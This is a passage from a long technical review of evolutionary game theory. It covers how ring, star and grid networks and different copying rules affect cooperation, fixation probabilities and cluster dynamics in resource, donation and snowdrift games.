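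This delay did limited harm in the simulations because half the players cooperated from the start, twice the share the resource needs to survive. The ring can only postpone full cooperation in this case, so the shortfall at time 40 is temporary, like the extra stock at w = 1.

If fewer players cooperate at the start, the delay can change the final outcome as well as the time it takes to reach it. With an initial stock of 0.5, the same approximation gives the starting share of cooperators needed for recovery as about 7% on a complete network and roughly 14% on a ring, because copying is slower on the ring. A population that starts with 10% cooperators would therefore recover on a complete network, but on a ring the stock would probably collapse before enough players had switched to cooperating.

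### Chance and the final outcome

The equation for dx/dt describes an average over many runs. In a single run on any regular network, as long as the stock stays fixed, each switch of strategy raises the number of cooperators with probability (1 − wR)/2 and lowers it with probability (1 + wR)/2. The arrangement of the players affects the time between switches, but not these probabilities.

The cooperators' fixation probability, meaning the probability that they take over the whole population, is therefore the same on every regular network of a given size. Antal and colleagues derive the formula for their model with a fixed advantage. Applied to the resource game with R held constant, it says that i cooperators among N players take over with probability

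(1 − gⁱ)/(1 − gᴺ), where g = (1 + wR)/(1 − wR).

With ten cooperators among twenty players, R = 0.1 and w = 1, this probability is 12%. At R = 0.5 it is less than one in 50,000, so cooperators have a realistic chance only after the stock has shrunk. Chance matters less in larger populations. If 100 of 200 players cooperate at R = 0.1, the probability is about two in a billion, and the stock R has to fall to 0.01 for the probability to return to 12%.

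When w or R is zero, the formula no longer applies and the answer is simpler. *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (Redner, 2017) explains it for the voter model, in which people repeatedly adopt the opinion of a random neighbour. On a regular network, the share holding each opinion stays constant on average. Since everyone eventually agrees, an opinion that starts with 30% of the population must win 30% of the time.

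In the actual game, the stock changes while players copy, so the result no longer holds exactly. On a ring, players make more of their switches after the stock has shrunk, when defectors have little advantage. At w = 1, a small group of cooperators should therefore take over somewhat more often on a ring than on a complete network of the same size.

The network has a much larger effect on how long a takeover lasts. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (Sood, Antal and Redner, 2007) reports that the average time to agreement in the voter model is proportional to N on a complete network and to N² on a one-dimensional lattice, such as a ring. For 200 players who copy at the speed of the resource game, the last mixed links take on the order of 200 time units to disappear on a complete network and 8,000 on a ring. A simulation of 40 time units ends long before then on either network.

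Averages can also hide large differences between runs. *Fitness dependence of the fixation-time distribution for evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (2018) compares the two networks under a birth-death rule. If one type has a constant advantage, takeover times on a large ring follow a normal distribution. Without an advantage, the times are highly skewed on both networks, so a few runs take far longer than the rest. The resource game at w = 1 moves from a constant advantage towards no advantage as the stock runs out.

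Removing links does not always slow takeover, though. *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations* (2014) calculates takeover times for populations of four. The complete network was the fastest when neither type had an advantage, but a ring was faster than a "diamond", which is the same ring with one extra link across the middle. The diamond is not regular, because the extra link gives two players three neighbours and leaves the other two with two.

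### Hubs count for more

Most trees also have players with different numbers of neighbours, so the equation for dx/dt has to weight each player by its degree. When a player with many neighbours is the one who may switch, any particular one of its links is less likely to be chosen, and the weighting cancels this effect exactly. Antal and colleagues obtain such an equation for their model. In the resource game, the degree-weighted share of cooperators changes at the rate −wR × m/2 on any network.

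The ordinary share can then move against selection for a while. One example is a star of twenty players, with R = 0.5 and w = 1, in which the hub cooperates and everyone else defects. When picked, a defector copies the hub with probability 0.25, and the hub copies a defector with probability 0.75. But a defector is picked in nineteen steps out of twenty, so on average cooperators gain 0.24 players per step from defectors copying the hub and lose only 0.04 from the hub copying a defector. The number of cooperators therefore rises at first, although copying favours defection. The weighted share, in which the hub counts as much as the other nineteen together, falls from the start.

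Without selection, the weighted share stays constant on average. It starts at one half in this example, so the hub's strategy wins half the time, however many players surround it. Sood and Redner found this result for the voter model in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*. The result depends on who initiates the copying. Sood and colleagues also analyse the reverse rule, in which a random player imposes its strategy on a neighbour. A lone hub then wins with probability only about 1/N², because the players around it keep overwriting its strategy.

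If cooperators start in random places, the hub is as likely to be a cooperator as a defector, and these effects largely cancel across runs, though they make single runs less predictable. Sood and colleagues describe this with an effective population size, which is N times the square of the average degree, divided by the average squared degree. For a star of twenty players it is 3.8, so chance plays about as large a role as in a complete network of four.

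A star has as few links as a ring with one link missing, but it reaches agreement much faster. In Sood and Redner's approximation, the time does not grow with the number of players. Mixed links also disappear quickly on a star, but this happens because one strategy takes over the whole network, not because clusters grow. At w = 1 this would also raise the average level of cooperation, since many runs would end in universal cooperation before selection had much time to act. The stock in those runs would then stay at 0.3, so a higher average stock could be a true steady state here. A tree can behave more like a ring or more like a star depending on its shape, and the label "connectivity 0.1" fits both.

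### Cluster edges in another model of restraint

In a different kind of model, the pace of change also depends on what happens at the edges of clusters. *Dynamics of collective action to conserve a large common-pool resource* (Andersson, Bratsberg and colleagues, 2021) simulates 1,089 people who influence one another's willingness to conserve a resource. The model is meant for resources such as the atmosphere, which are so large that users may see no warning until it is almost too late. The simulation therefore leaves out the stock of the resource, and nobody compares payoffs.

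Each person's behaviour is a number between −1 (full defection) and 1 (full cooperation). At every step, a random person updates their behaviour in response to its current value, a random neighbour's behaviour and an outside influence that acts on everyone, such as laws or the media. Most people start closer to defection, and the outside influence favours cooperation.

Cooperation first declined, as people with firm positions won over undecided neighbours and the population split into opposing clusters. After that, people changed their behaviour only where clusters met. The outside influence gave cooperators a small advantage there, and the defecting clusters slowly shrank. This second stage resembles the resource game at w = −1.

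Andersson and colleagues tested the role of the network by varying the number of links while keeping the type of network the same, scale-free with tight local groups. More links sped up the change to cooperation, but the gain levelled off once people had many neighbours. They attribute the levelling off to the limited size of the population, in which well-connected people can reach almost everyone in two steps. Vazquez and Eguíluz's formula may point to another reason, since adding neighbours raises the fraction of mixed links quickly when players have few neighbours and hardly at all when they have many. The formula is only a rough guide here because it is based on a different copying rule.

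Making the best-connected player, the hub, a permanent cooperator led the rest of the population to cooperate much sooner. On a grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, a permanent cooperator made almost no difference. As on the star, the effect came from the hub's many links.

Local influence could change the final outcome in this model, as well as the time taken to reach it. With a weaker outside influence, about half the simulated populations ended in full cooperation and half in full defection, depending on the details of each run. The population's own behaviour adds to the pressure on its members, so an early majority of defectors can become entrenched before the outside influence takes hold. Copying in the resource game has no such reinforcement, because a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with the same probability whether the defector's other neighbours cooperate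 or defect.

Andersson and colleagues argue that the speed of change deserves as much attention as its end point, because a resource may suffer irreversible damage before people agree to protect it. In the resource game, this danger arises at w = −1 when few players cooperate at the start. At w = 1, the same slowness helps the resource for a time, because the ring delays the spread of defection.

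## When payoffs come from neighbours, can cooperators survive on a ring?

In the resource game, a ring slows selection, but cooperators earn nothing extra from being next to each other. When players earn from their neighbours instead, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators collects a benefit from each of them. It can earn more than the defectors at the edge of the group, and if others copy it, cooperation can persist or even spread. This mechanism is called network reciprocity. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as clusters shielding cooperators from exploitation. Whether network reciprocity works on a ring depends on whose payoffs the players compare.

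The idea goes back to *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*, a 1992 paper by Martin Nowak and Robert May. They simulated players on a square grid who played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and then copied the highest earner nearby. Cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely, although everyone would have defected if all players met one another.

*Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) gives an example with R = 1, S = P = 0 and T between 5/3 and 8/3. On this grid, defectors cannot invade a solid rectangle of cooperators at least three players wide and three long. In a three-by-three block, the central cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8. A defector beside the middle of a side touches three cooperators and earns 3T, which is less than 8. The other cooperators all touch the centre, so they copy it and keep cooperating. The block doesn't grow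 either, because the cooperators on its sides earn at most 5, which is less than 3T.

### The edge of a cluster

A ring is simpler than a grid because every cluster has two ends. Suppose a long run of cooperators meets a long run of defectors, and everyone plays the donation game with both neighbours. For each neighbour, a cooperator gives up c and the neighbour receives b.

| Position | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff | With b = 3, c = 1 |
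|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the cluster | 2 | 2b − 2c | 4 |
| Cooperator at the edge | 1 | b − 2c | 1 |
| Defector at the edge | 1 | b | 3 |
| Defector further away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under pairwise comparison, a strategy can change only when a cooperator and a defector at the edge of the cluster compare payoffs. The defector always earns 2c more. A larger benefit doesn't reduce this gap, because each of the two players has one cooperating neighbour and so receives the benefit once. The high earner inside the cluster has no influence, since the only players who see its payoff already cooperate.

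Clustering reduces the defector's lead. A lone cooperator earns −2c and trails its neighbours by b + 2c. One cooperating neighbour cuts the gap to 2c, but adding more cooperators to the cluster doesn't reduce it further. With b = 3, c = 1 and full selection pressure, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster who compares itself with the neighbouring defector switches with probability 0.625, the same as in a population where everyone meets everyone. For long clusters, the ring therefore only reduces the number of links between cooperators and defectors, as it does in the resource game.

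Under birth-death copying, the edge moves only when one of the two edge players reproduces and its copy replaces the other, so the comparison is again between the cooperator's payoff, b − 2c, and the defector's, b.

Szabó and Fáth conclude that cooperators on a chain should die out sooner or later under "any Darwinian selection rule", because the defector at the edge has the higher payoff. This holds for the two rules above but not for every rule, since some also depend on the payoffs of players further from the edge.

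Grids also give cooperators a chance that rings don't. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, a cooperator on a straight boundary between cooperators and defectors has three cooperating neighbours, while the defector facing it has one. On a ring, a cooperator at the boundary never has more cooperating neighbours than the defector it faces. In Hauert's simulations of group games on a grid, cooperators survived in a small range of conditions even though players compared themselves with only one random neighbour.

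### Choosing between two neighbours

Under death-birth copying, a player chooses between its two neighbours' strategies, and its own payoff doesn't count. Two players at each edge can change:

- The edge defector chooses between a cooperator who earns b − 2c and a defector who earns 0.
- The edge cooperator chooses between a cooperator who earns 2b − 2c and a defector who earns b.

In both cases the cooperating neighbour earns more than the defecting one if b is greater than 2c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the edge defector's cooperating neighbour earns 1 and its defecting neighbour earns 0, while the edge cooperator's neighbours earn 4 and 3. If fitness is 1 plus a tenth of the payoff, the edge defector switches to cooperation with probability 0.52, and the edge cooperator switches to defection with probability 0.48. The edge therefore tends to move towards the defectors' side, even though the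 edge cooperator earns less than the edge defector.

Under the imitation rule, a player also considers its own payoff. An edge defector compares three payoffs: its own b, its defecting neighbour's 0 and its cooperating neighbour's b − 2c. Without selection, it would switch to cooperation with probability one third. Weak selection raises this probability only if b − 2c exceeds the average of the three payoffs, (2b − 2c)/3, which requires b > 4c. The same condition lowers the edge cooperator's probability of defecting below one third. At b = 3 and c = 1, death-birth copying therefore favours cooperators on the ring, while imitation favours defectors.

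### Exact thresholds

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary games on cycles*, calculated these effects exactly. A single newcomer on a ring always gives rise to one unbroken cluster, so they only had to track the cluster's length. They compared how often a lone cooperator takes over a population of defectors with how often a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators. Selection favours cooperation if the lone cooperator takes over more often.

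On a ring of N players under weak selection, death-birth copying favours cooperators only when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds 2 + 4/(N − 4), and imitation favours them only when b/c exceeds 4 + 18/(N − 6). Birth-death copying never favours cooperators.

| Copying rule | Payoffs that compete at the edge | Large ring | 20 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The player's own and one neighbour's | Never | Never |
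| Birth-death | Those of the two edge players | Never | Never |
| Death-birth | Both neighbours' | b/c > 2 | b/c > 2.25 |
| Imitation | Both neighbours' and the player's own | b/c > 4 | b/c > 5.29 |

The thresholds are higher on small rings partly because a lone cooperator earns −2c. This puts it at a disadvantage in the first steps towards a takeover, and those steps make up a larger share of the total on a small ring.

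The assumption of weak selection matters less for the thresholds on a large ring. If fitness is positive and rises linearly with payoff, the comparisons at a long edge balance at b = 2c or b = 4c, depending on the rule, however strong selection is. Ohtsuki and Nowak give an example with R = 10, S = 1, T = 11 and P = 2, which is a donation game with b = 9 and c = 1 plus 2 added to every payoff. In this game, cooperators have the advantage under both rules, whether selection is weak or strong.

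But such an advantage can be very small. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, the ring has 20 players, and the game contributes 1% of fitness. Under death-birth copying, a lone cooperator takes over about 5.3% of the time and a lone defector about 4.7%, compared with 5% for either without selection. So the thresholds show which strategy selection favours, but a lone cooperator will usually fail even above them.

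The same calculation covers the other two games. On a large ring with weak selection, death-birth copying favours cooperation if 3R + S is greater than T + 3P, while birth-death copying favours it if R + S is greater than T + P. For the stag hunt with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, death-birth copying favours stag hunters, and birth-death copying favours neither strategy. The snowdrift game with R = 2, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0 gives the same results.

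### Copying the strategy with the best average

Economists found a more robust form of cooperation on rings a decade earlier. In *Altruists, Egoists and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model*, Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked (1996) studied altruists, who give a benefit to both neighbours, and egoists, who do not. In every period, each player adopts the strategy with the higher average payoff among itself and its two neighbours. All players update at once, and the process involves no randomness.

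Altruists can survive if their total cost is less than half the benefit that each neighbour receives. In the donation game, this means b/c > 4. The threshold is the same as for imitation because players weigh the same three payoffs. An edge egoist compares the edge altruist's payoff of b − 2c with the egoists' average of b/2, and the altruist's payoff is higher if b > 4c.

Below this cost limit, clusters develop as follows:

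- One or two altruists on their own disappear. Three in a row can survive, because the one in the middle earns enough to keep the other two from switching.
- A cluster of more than three egoists shrinks from both ends, since the egoists inside it earn nothing and pull down the average.
- Two egoists between altruists are stable, because each has an altruist on one side and earns b.
- A single egoist earns 2b, so both neighbours copy it. The outer two of the resulting three then switch back, and the cycle repeats.

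If any altruists survive, they end up in clusters of at least three, separated by egoist clusters that contain two players on average, so at least 60% of the population are altruists. Starting with five altruists in a row guarantees that some survive. On a ring of 200 players who each choose their first strategy by tossing a coin, there is about a 97% chance of at least one such row, and shorter rows are sometimes enough.

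Cooperators can advance here only because players compare average payoffs, so the high payoff of a defector bordering a cluster of cooperators is averaged with the zero earned by the defector behind it. *Random Topologies and the emergence of cooperation* (2010) examines a ring on which players instead copy the single highest earner among themselves and their neighbours, much as in Nowak and May's simulations. A cluster of three cooperators can survive under this rule, because the players at its edges copy the one in the middle. But it cannot grow, because a defector bordering the cluster always earns more than the cooperator next to it. A lone defector between two cooperators earns even more than the cooperator in the middle of a cluster, and can destroy the cluster. Starting from half the population, cooperators fell to about 14%.

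*Beyond pairwise strategy updating in the prisoner's dilemma game*, a 2012 paper, finds a similar benefit when players compare each strategy's average payoff nearby. Cooperators needed clusters of about 76 players to survive under pairwise copying, but only about seven when players compared these averages.

### Rare random changes

Copying alone cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, so Eshel and colleagues also let players occasionally change strategy at random. These random changes seem bad for altruists, because a single egoist among altruists thrives while a single altruist among egoists vanishes.

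They found instead that when random changes are rare and the ring is large, the population spends almost all its time in states with at least 60% altruists. If three neighbouring players happen to become altruists at the same time, altruism can spread through a population of egoists. New egoists form only small pockets, and if two pockets merge, the combined pocket shrinks again. To eliminate altruism, random changes would have to break up every altruist cluster at once, and the number of changes needed grows with the size of the ring.

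This result can change when players give to and learn from four neighbours instead of two. Rare changes still favour altruists if the total cost of altruism is between 5/6 and 1 times the benefit to one neighbour, but they lead to universal egoism if the cost is between 3/4 and 5/6. At the lower cost, smaller clusters of altruists can survive, so egoists can settle close enough together that one more, in the right place, can eliminate all the remaining altruists. However, this requires a very particular sequence of changes, which becomes so unlikely on a large enough ring that the prediction of universal egoism no longer holds. Eshel and colleagues leave open which outcome is the better guide.

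A third strategy, partial cooperation, can also limit the spread of altruism. Herings, Peeters and colleagues found this in *Naïve Imitation and Partial Cooperation in a Local Public Goods Model*, where players again copied the strategy with the best local average payoff. Large groups of altruists at the start helped partial cooperation to spread.

### Whose payoffs should a player compare?

A cooperator is at a disadvantage against anyone it plays with, because its contribution raises that player's payoff. On a ring of more than four players, two players on opposite sides of a third avoid this disadvantage because they don't play with each other. They also share only that one neighbour, so the one with more cooperators around it can earn a higher payoff. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* describes pairwise comparison as competition between neighbours, and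 death-birth copying as competition between players two steps apart.

Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, adds that winning the second kind of competition also improves a cooperator's surroundings. The player in the middle becomes a cooperator and then provides benefits to the neighbour it copied. Bergstrom and Stark (1993), in *How Altruism Can Prevail in an Evolutionary Environment*, make the related point that altruism can prevail among people who learn from one another when those who interact are likely to share a role model.

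Whether cooperation can have an advantage depends on which step payoffs affect, not on whether birth or death comes first. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* considers a version of birth-death copying in which a random player reproduces and its offspring is more likely to replace a less successful neighbour. The condition for cooperation is the same as under the death-birth rule, because payoffs again decide a competition between two neighbours of the same player. If payoffs instead affect the first step, by determining who reproduces, the condition is the same as in a population where everyone meets everyone, and cooperation is never at an advantage.

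Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, put several of these rules into one formula. A player consults s neighbours and gives its own payoff a weight θ between 0 and 1. For a large ring on which everyone consults both neighbours, the formula reduces to

b/c > 2(1 + θ)/(1 − θ).

At θ = 0 this is the death-birth threshold of 2, and at θ = 1/3 it is the imitation threshold of 4. The threshold rises to 6 when a player's own payoff counts as much as both neighbours' together, and to 18 at θ = 0.8. On a ring of 20 players, no benefit is large enough once θ reaches 0.8. The more weight players give to their own payoff, the more the outcome depends on the comparison between a cooperator and the defector next to it, which the cooperator always loses.

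If players consult only one neighbour and also consider their own payoff, cooperators are at a disadvantage at any θ. If they instead ignore their own payoff, they have nothing to compare and copy at random.

### Does more information help?

On a ring, players can consult at most two neighbours, so the important difference is between consulting one and consulting two. Recent work suggests that on other regular networks, consulting more than two neighbours makes no further difference if players ignore their own payoff. Lin and colleagues derive this for games played in pairs.

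Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, tested this on a small grid. They kept each player earning from eight neighbours and removed links from the comparing network, so that players could observe all eight, six or four of them. The ratio needed for cooperation was 20.44 in all three cases.

The source of the information can matter more than the amount. Lin and colleagues also study group games, where a player may consult several people from one group or people from different groups. Suppose everyone belongs to two groups of three, and each group multiplies its members' contributions by r before sharing them equally. If a player consults both other members of one group, then by Lin and colleagues' formula cooperation needs r to exceed 3, but at that level contributors get back more than they put in, so there is no dilemma. If the player consults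 one person from each group, the threshold falls to 1.8. People in the same group benefit from each other's contributions, so a cooperator compared with a defector in the same group is at the same disadvantage as a cooperator compared with the neighbouring defector at the edge of a cluster.

Findings differ on whether cooperation benefits when some players have more information than others. Zhao and colleagues found that unequal access to information made cooperation easier, even when everyone earned from the same number of neighbours. They found the same benefit when access changed over time to match records of contacts in an office, a school and a village. Wang found that on regular networks the number of neighbours each player consulted made little difference.

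The two models restrict information in different ways, which may explain the disagreement. In Zhao and colleagues' model, removing a link stops both players from observing each other, so a player who sees few others can also be copied by few. In Wang's model, a player who consults few neighbours can still be seen by all of its neighbours. Neither paper tests a ring, where permanently removing two comparing links would split the population in two.

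How people choose whom to copy is a separate question. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026) points out that pairwise comparison is computationally efficient, which makes it convenient for simulations. On a ring, using this rule is enough to prevent network reciprocity from helping cooperators in the donation game. *When groups attract* (2026) lets players adopt a role model's way of copying along with its behaviour, so the rule isn't fixed in advance.

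### Local comparison with shared earnings

Even a favourable copying rule cannot protect cooperators on a ring if every player earns from games with all the others. Ohtsuki and Nowak analysed this case, with players still copying only their neighbours on the ring. Under weak selection, all three of their copying rules give the same condition for favouring cooperators. In the donation game, that condition is b + (N − 1)c < 0, which is impossible when benefits and costs are positive. Every defector earns more than every cooperator in this setting, so it makes no difference which neighbours a player consults.

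Cooperators face both obstacles in Tu and colleagues' resource game, because players harvest from one pool and compare themselves with one neighbour at a time. Replacing pairwise comparison with death-birth copying would remove only the second obstacle. As long as players tend to copy higher earners, defectors would keep their advantage at every edge until the resource ran out. In the donation game, a ring can protect cooperators only if the benefits they provide go mainly to their neighbours. Players must also compare people who do not benefit directly from each other, and must not give too much weight to their own payoff.

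## When does having fewer neighbours help, and when does it harm?

When players have three or more neighbours, clusters no longer have just two ends, so theorists track averages instead of cluster boundaries. In these models, whether having few neighbours helps cooperation depends on the payoffs and on how players copy each other. Under pairwise comparison, having few neighbours strengthens whichever strategy earns more when the population is evenly split. Under death-birth copying, it usually gives cooperators an extra advantage. Both results assume a regular network, fixed payoffs and weak selection.

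### Counting a cooperator's neighbours

The calculation uses pair approximation. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, carry it out in these steps:

1. Describe the population by two numbers: the share x of cooperators, and the share q of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours. The frequencies of all other pairs follow from these.
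2. Assume that if we know a player's neighbour, the neighbour's other neighbours tell us nothing more about the player. The probability of any larger group is then a product of pair probabilities.
3. Work out how one copying step changes x and q.
4. Use the fact that selection is weak. Copying changes q quickly, while payoffs change x slowly, so q settles before x has moved much. It settles at q = x + (1 − x)/(k − 1).
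5. Put this value of q into the payoffs to find out whether x rises or falls.

For step 5, take a cooperator and a defector who are linked, each with k neighbours. One of the cooperator's neighbours is the defector. Among the other k − 1, on average one is a cooperator by common descent, and the remaining k − 2 are like random members of the population. The same holds for the defector, with the strategies reversed. In the notation of the payoff table, their expected earnings are:

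- cooperator: S + R + (k − 2)π_C
- defector: T + P + (k − 2)π_D

Here π_C and π_D are the average payoffs in a population where everyone meets everyone. Under pairwise comparison, the difference between the two sums decides which strategy spreads. Dividing it by k − 2 gives

dx/dt ∝ x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D + m), with m = (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2).

This is the replicator equation on graphs. Ohtsuki and Nowak derived it for any number of strategies. The network acts like a change to the payoff table that adds m to S and subtracts m from T. The size of m depends on the copying rule:

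| Copying rule | Added term m |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison or birth-death | [(R − P) − (T − S)]/(k − 2) |
| Death-birth | [(R − P) − (T − S)/(k + 1)]/(k − 2) |
| Imitation | [(R − P) − 3(T − S)/(k + 3)]/(k − 2) |

R − P is how much more a cooperator earns from a cooperating neighbour than a defector earns from a defecting one. T − S is how much more a defector earns than a cooperator when the two play each other. This second difference counts in full under pairwise comparison, where the competitors also play each other, but much less under death-birth copying, where they do not.

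As the number of neighbours k grows, m approaches zero and the equation reduces to the ordinary replicator equation. At k = 2 the formula divides by zero, so rings need the exact calculations in the previous section. The full equation also contains the factor (k − 2)/(k − 1), which slows selection, as in the resource game, but unlike m cannot change its direction.

### A benefit for every neighbour's cost

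In the donation game, a cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours. Under death-birth copying, it competes with a defector for the place of a player linked to both. Both competitors have the same chance of a benefit from that player. Among their other neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector has, which is worth b. Cooperators therefore have the advantage if b is greater than kc, or

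b/c > k.

This is the rule of Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues. For imitation, the threshold is k + 2. Under pairwise comparison, the defector also receives a benefit from the cooperator it is compared with, which cancels the cooperator's extra b. The cooperator's payoff is then kc lower than the defector's, just as it is 2c lower at the edge of a cluster on a ring. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that birth-death copying never favours cooperation on a regular network under weak selection, however the cooperators are arranged at the start.

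The rule b/c > k assumes weak selection, a population much larger than k, and a network without short loops. As on the ring, "favoured" means only that a lone cooperator takes over more often than a lone defector.

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* replaces the rule with a formula that is exact under weak selection for any network. It uses random walkers, who move along the links and choose each step at random. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average times until two walkers meet if they start at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. Under death-birth copying, the threshold is

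b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁), provided that t₃ is greater than t₁.

Meeting times matter because players inherit their strategies along chains of copying. Two players' chains, traced backwards, behave like random walkers and meet at a common ancestor. The longer the chains take to meet, the more time the players spend with different strategies. The formula compares a cooperator with a competitor two steps away. The competitor cooperates less often, which saves it costs in proportion to t₂. But the cooperator has more cooperating neighbours, an advantage proportional to t₃ − t₁.

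For a regular network of N players, the formula reduces to (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which gives these thresholds for b/c:

| Neighbours (k) | 20 players | 200 players | Very large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.02 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.1 | 4 |
| 8 | 36 | 8.6 | 8 |
| 10 | never | 11 | 10 |

In a small population, the simple rule can greatly underestimate the benefit needed for cooperation. If each player is linked to half the population or more, no benefit is large enough, which rules out cooperation on complete networks. With 25 players and eight neighbours each, the threshold is 20.44, as Zhao and colleagues also found on their small grid.

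If players have different numbers of neighbours, the average degree no longer determines the threshold. Even two networks of six players with the same list of degrees can have different thresholds. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. On 71% of them, a large enough benefit favoured cooperation, and the threshold was always above the average degree. In the paper's simulations, the formula remained accurate when cooperation cost 2.5% of fitness. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses the same approach for games that can change from one round to the next.

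The strength of links matters as well as their number. Suppose each player in a large population has three ordinary neighbours and one close partner, who counts w times as much as each of the others, both for payoffs and for copying. The threshold is (w + 3)²/(w² + 3). It is 4 if all the links are equal, as the simple rule predicts, but only 2.3 if w = 5. Close partners can even make cooperation possible on a complete network. With 20 players, the partner has to count more than about 6.5 times as much as anyone else. Having few neighbours thus helps cooperators partly because it concentrates their dealings on people who also deal mostly with them.

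### From half the population to none

In the donation game, the same strategy has the advantage whatever the share of cooperators, x. Other prisoner's dilemmas can have intermediate outcomes. *Lower network degrees promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with environmental feedback* (Stella, Baar and Bauso, 2022) uses an example from Ohtsuki and Nowak with R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1. If everyone meets everyone, the difference between cooperators' and defectors' payoffs is π_C − π_D = −2x − 1, so defectors always do better.

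When players have three neighbours each and use death-birth copying, the added term is (5 − 1) − 8/4 = 2. The sum becomes −2x + 1, which is positive when fewer than half the players cooperate and negative when more than half do, so the population settles at an even split. With nine neighbours, the added term is only about 0.46, so the sum is negative at every x and cooperators die out even if they start as 80% of the population.

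Stella and colleagues say cooperators survive in this game when players have fewer than 4 neighbours, but their own formula gives a threshold of about 4.56. Cooperation would therefore survive with four neighbours per player, though only 10% of players would cooperate. A later section covers the second half of their paper, where the payoffs change with the environment.

Having few neighbours can also make the outcome depend on how many players cooperate at the start. Ohtsuki and Nowak show this with the payoffs R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8. With three neighbours per player, cooperators take over if they start as more than five sevenths of the population, and defectors take over otherwise. This contradicts a remark by Stella and colleagues that universal cooperation is unstable however many neighbours players have.

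### The snowdrift game

A network can reduce cooperation only in games where some cooperators would survive if everyone met everyone. The snowdrift game is one example, because cooperators and defectors coexist under those conditions.

The payoffs can be rescaled to R = 1, S = 1 − r, T = 1 + r and P = 0, where r = c/(2b − c) rises with the cost of shovelling. Without a network, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − r. Under pairwise comparison with weak selection, the added term changes this to

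x = 1 − r + (1 − 2r)/(k − 2).

| r | Everyone meets everyone | k = 8 | k = 4 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 77% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Having fewer neighbours enlarges whichever group is already in the majority, so it helps cooperation when r is below 0.5 (b/c above 3/2) and harms it when r is above 0.5. This threshold is the same for every k. The snowdrift game in the first section, with b = 3 and c = 2, has r = 0.5, so these networks would not change its even mix of cooperators and defectors. Cooperators vanish when r exceeds 1 − 1/k, and defectors vanish when r is below 1/k.

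Under death-birth copying, a network helps cooperators in the snowdrift game at every cost-to-benefit ratio r, because the term it adds to a cooperator's payoff against a defector is always positive. With r = 0.7 and four neighbours, about 66% of players would cooperate, compared with 10% under birth-death copying.

Hauert and Doebeli found the harmful effect two years before this theory, in simulations published in *Nature* in 2004. Their players lived on grids and copied only neighbours who earned more, with a probability that rose with the difference in payoffs. The finding surprised researchers because the snowdrift game seems to favour cooperators more than the prisoner's dilemma does. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review, repeats the simulation for a grid where each player has eight neighbours. The grid increased cooperation only up to an r of about 0.15, where 85% of players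 would cooperate without a network. Above that, it reduced cooperation, so the harm began at a much lower r than the weak-selection formula predicts.

### Why compact clusters break up

*Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004), an interactive tutorial on Hauert's simulation website EvoLudo, lets readers watch the clusters develop. The surviving cooperators form compact groups in the prisoner's dilemma, but small clusters and thin threads in the snowdrift game. According to the tutorial, a straight front of cooperators can advance at first, but defectors break in once the front becomes uneven.

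On a grid with eight neighbours per player and r = 0.7, so that S = 0.3 and T = 1.7, a cooperator on a straight front has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5.9. The defector facing it has three and earns 5.1, so it may switch to cooperating, which creates a bump in the front. The defectors on either side of the bump then have four cooperating neighbours each and earn 6.8, while the new cooperator earns only 4.5 and the cooperators behind it earn 6.6 at most. The cooperators' advance therefore allows defectors to spread into the cluster.

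In the snowdrift game, small fragments survive because a lone cooperator among defectors earns 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, while each defector next to it earns 1.7. In the prisoner's dilemma, S (a cooperator's payoff against a defector) is negative, so a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors around it. Scattered cooperators can thus do better than neighbouring defectors in the snowdrift game, but copying works against scattering by making neighbours alike.

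The review points to the copying rule, rather than the shape of clusters, to explain why networks seemed to help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and harm it in the snowdrift game. The payoffs change smoothly from one game to the other as S passes through zero, so an abrupt change in how clusters grow would be odd. But the copying rules differed. Nowak and May's players copied the highest earner nearby, while Hauert and Doebeli's did so less reliably. When the review used Nowak and May's rule for the snowdrift game, the grid helped cooperators for r up to about 0.7.

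Cluster shapes help explain how cooperators lose ground in the snowdrift game, but the contrast with the prisoner's dilemma also has a simpler explanation. Baseline cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is zero, so a network could not lower it further, and any harmful effect would be invisible.

### Stronger selection and other games

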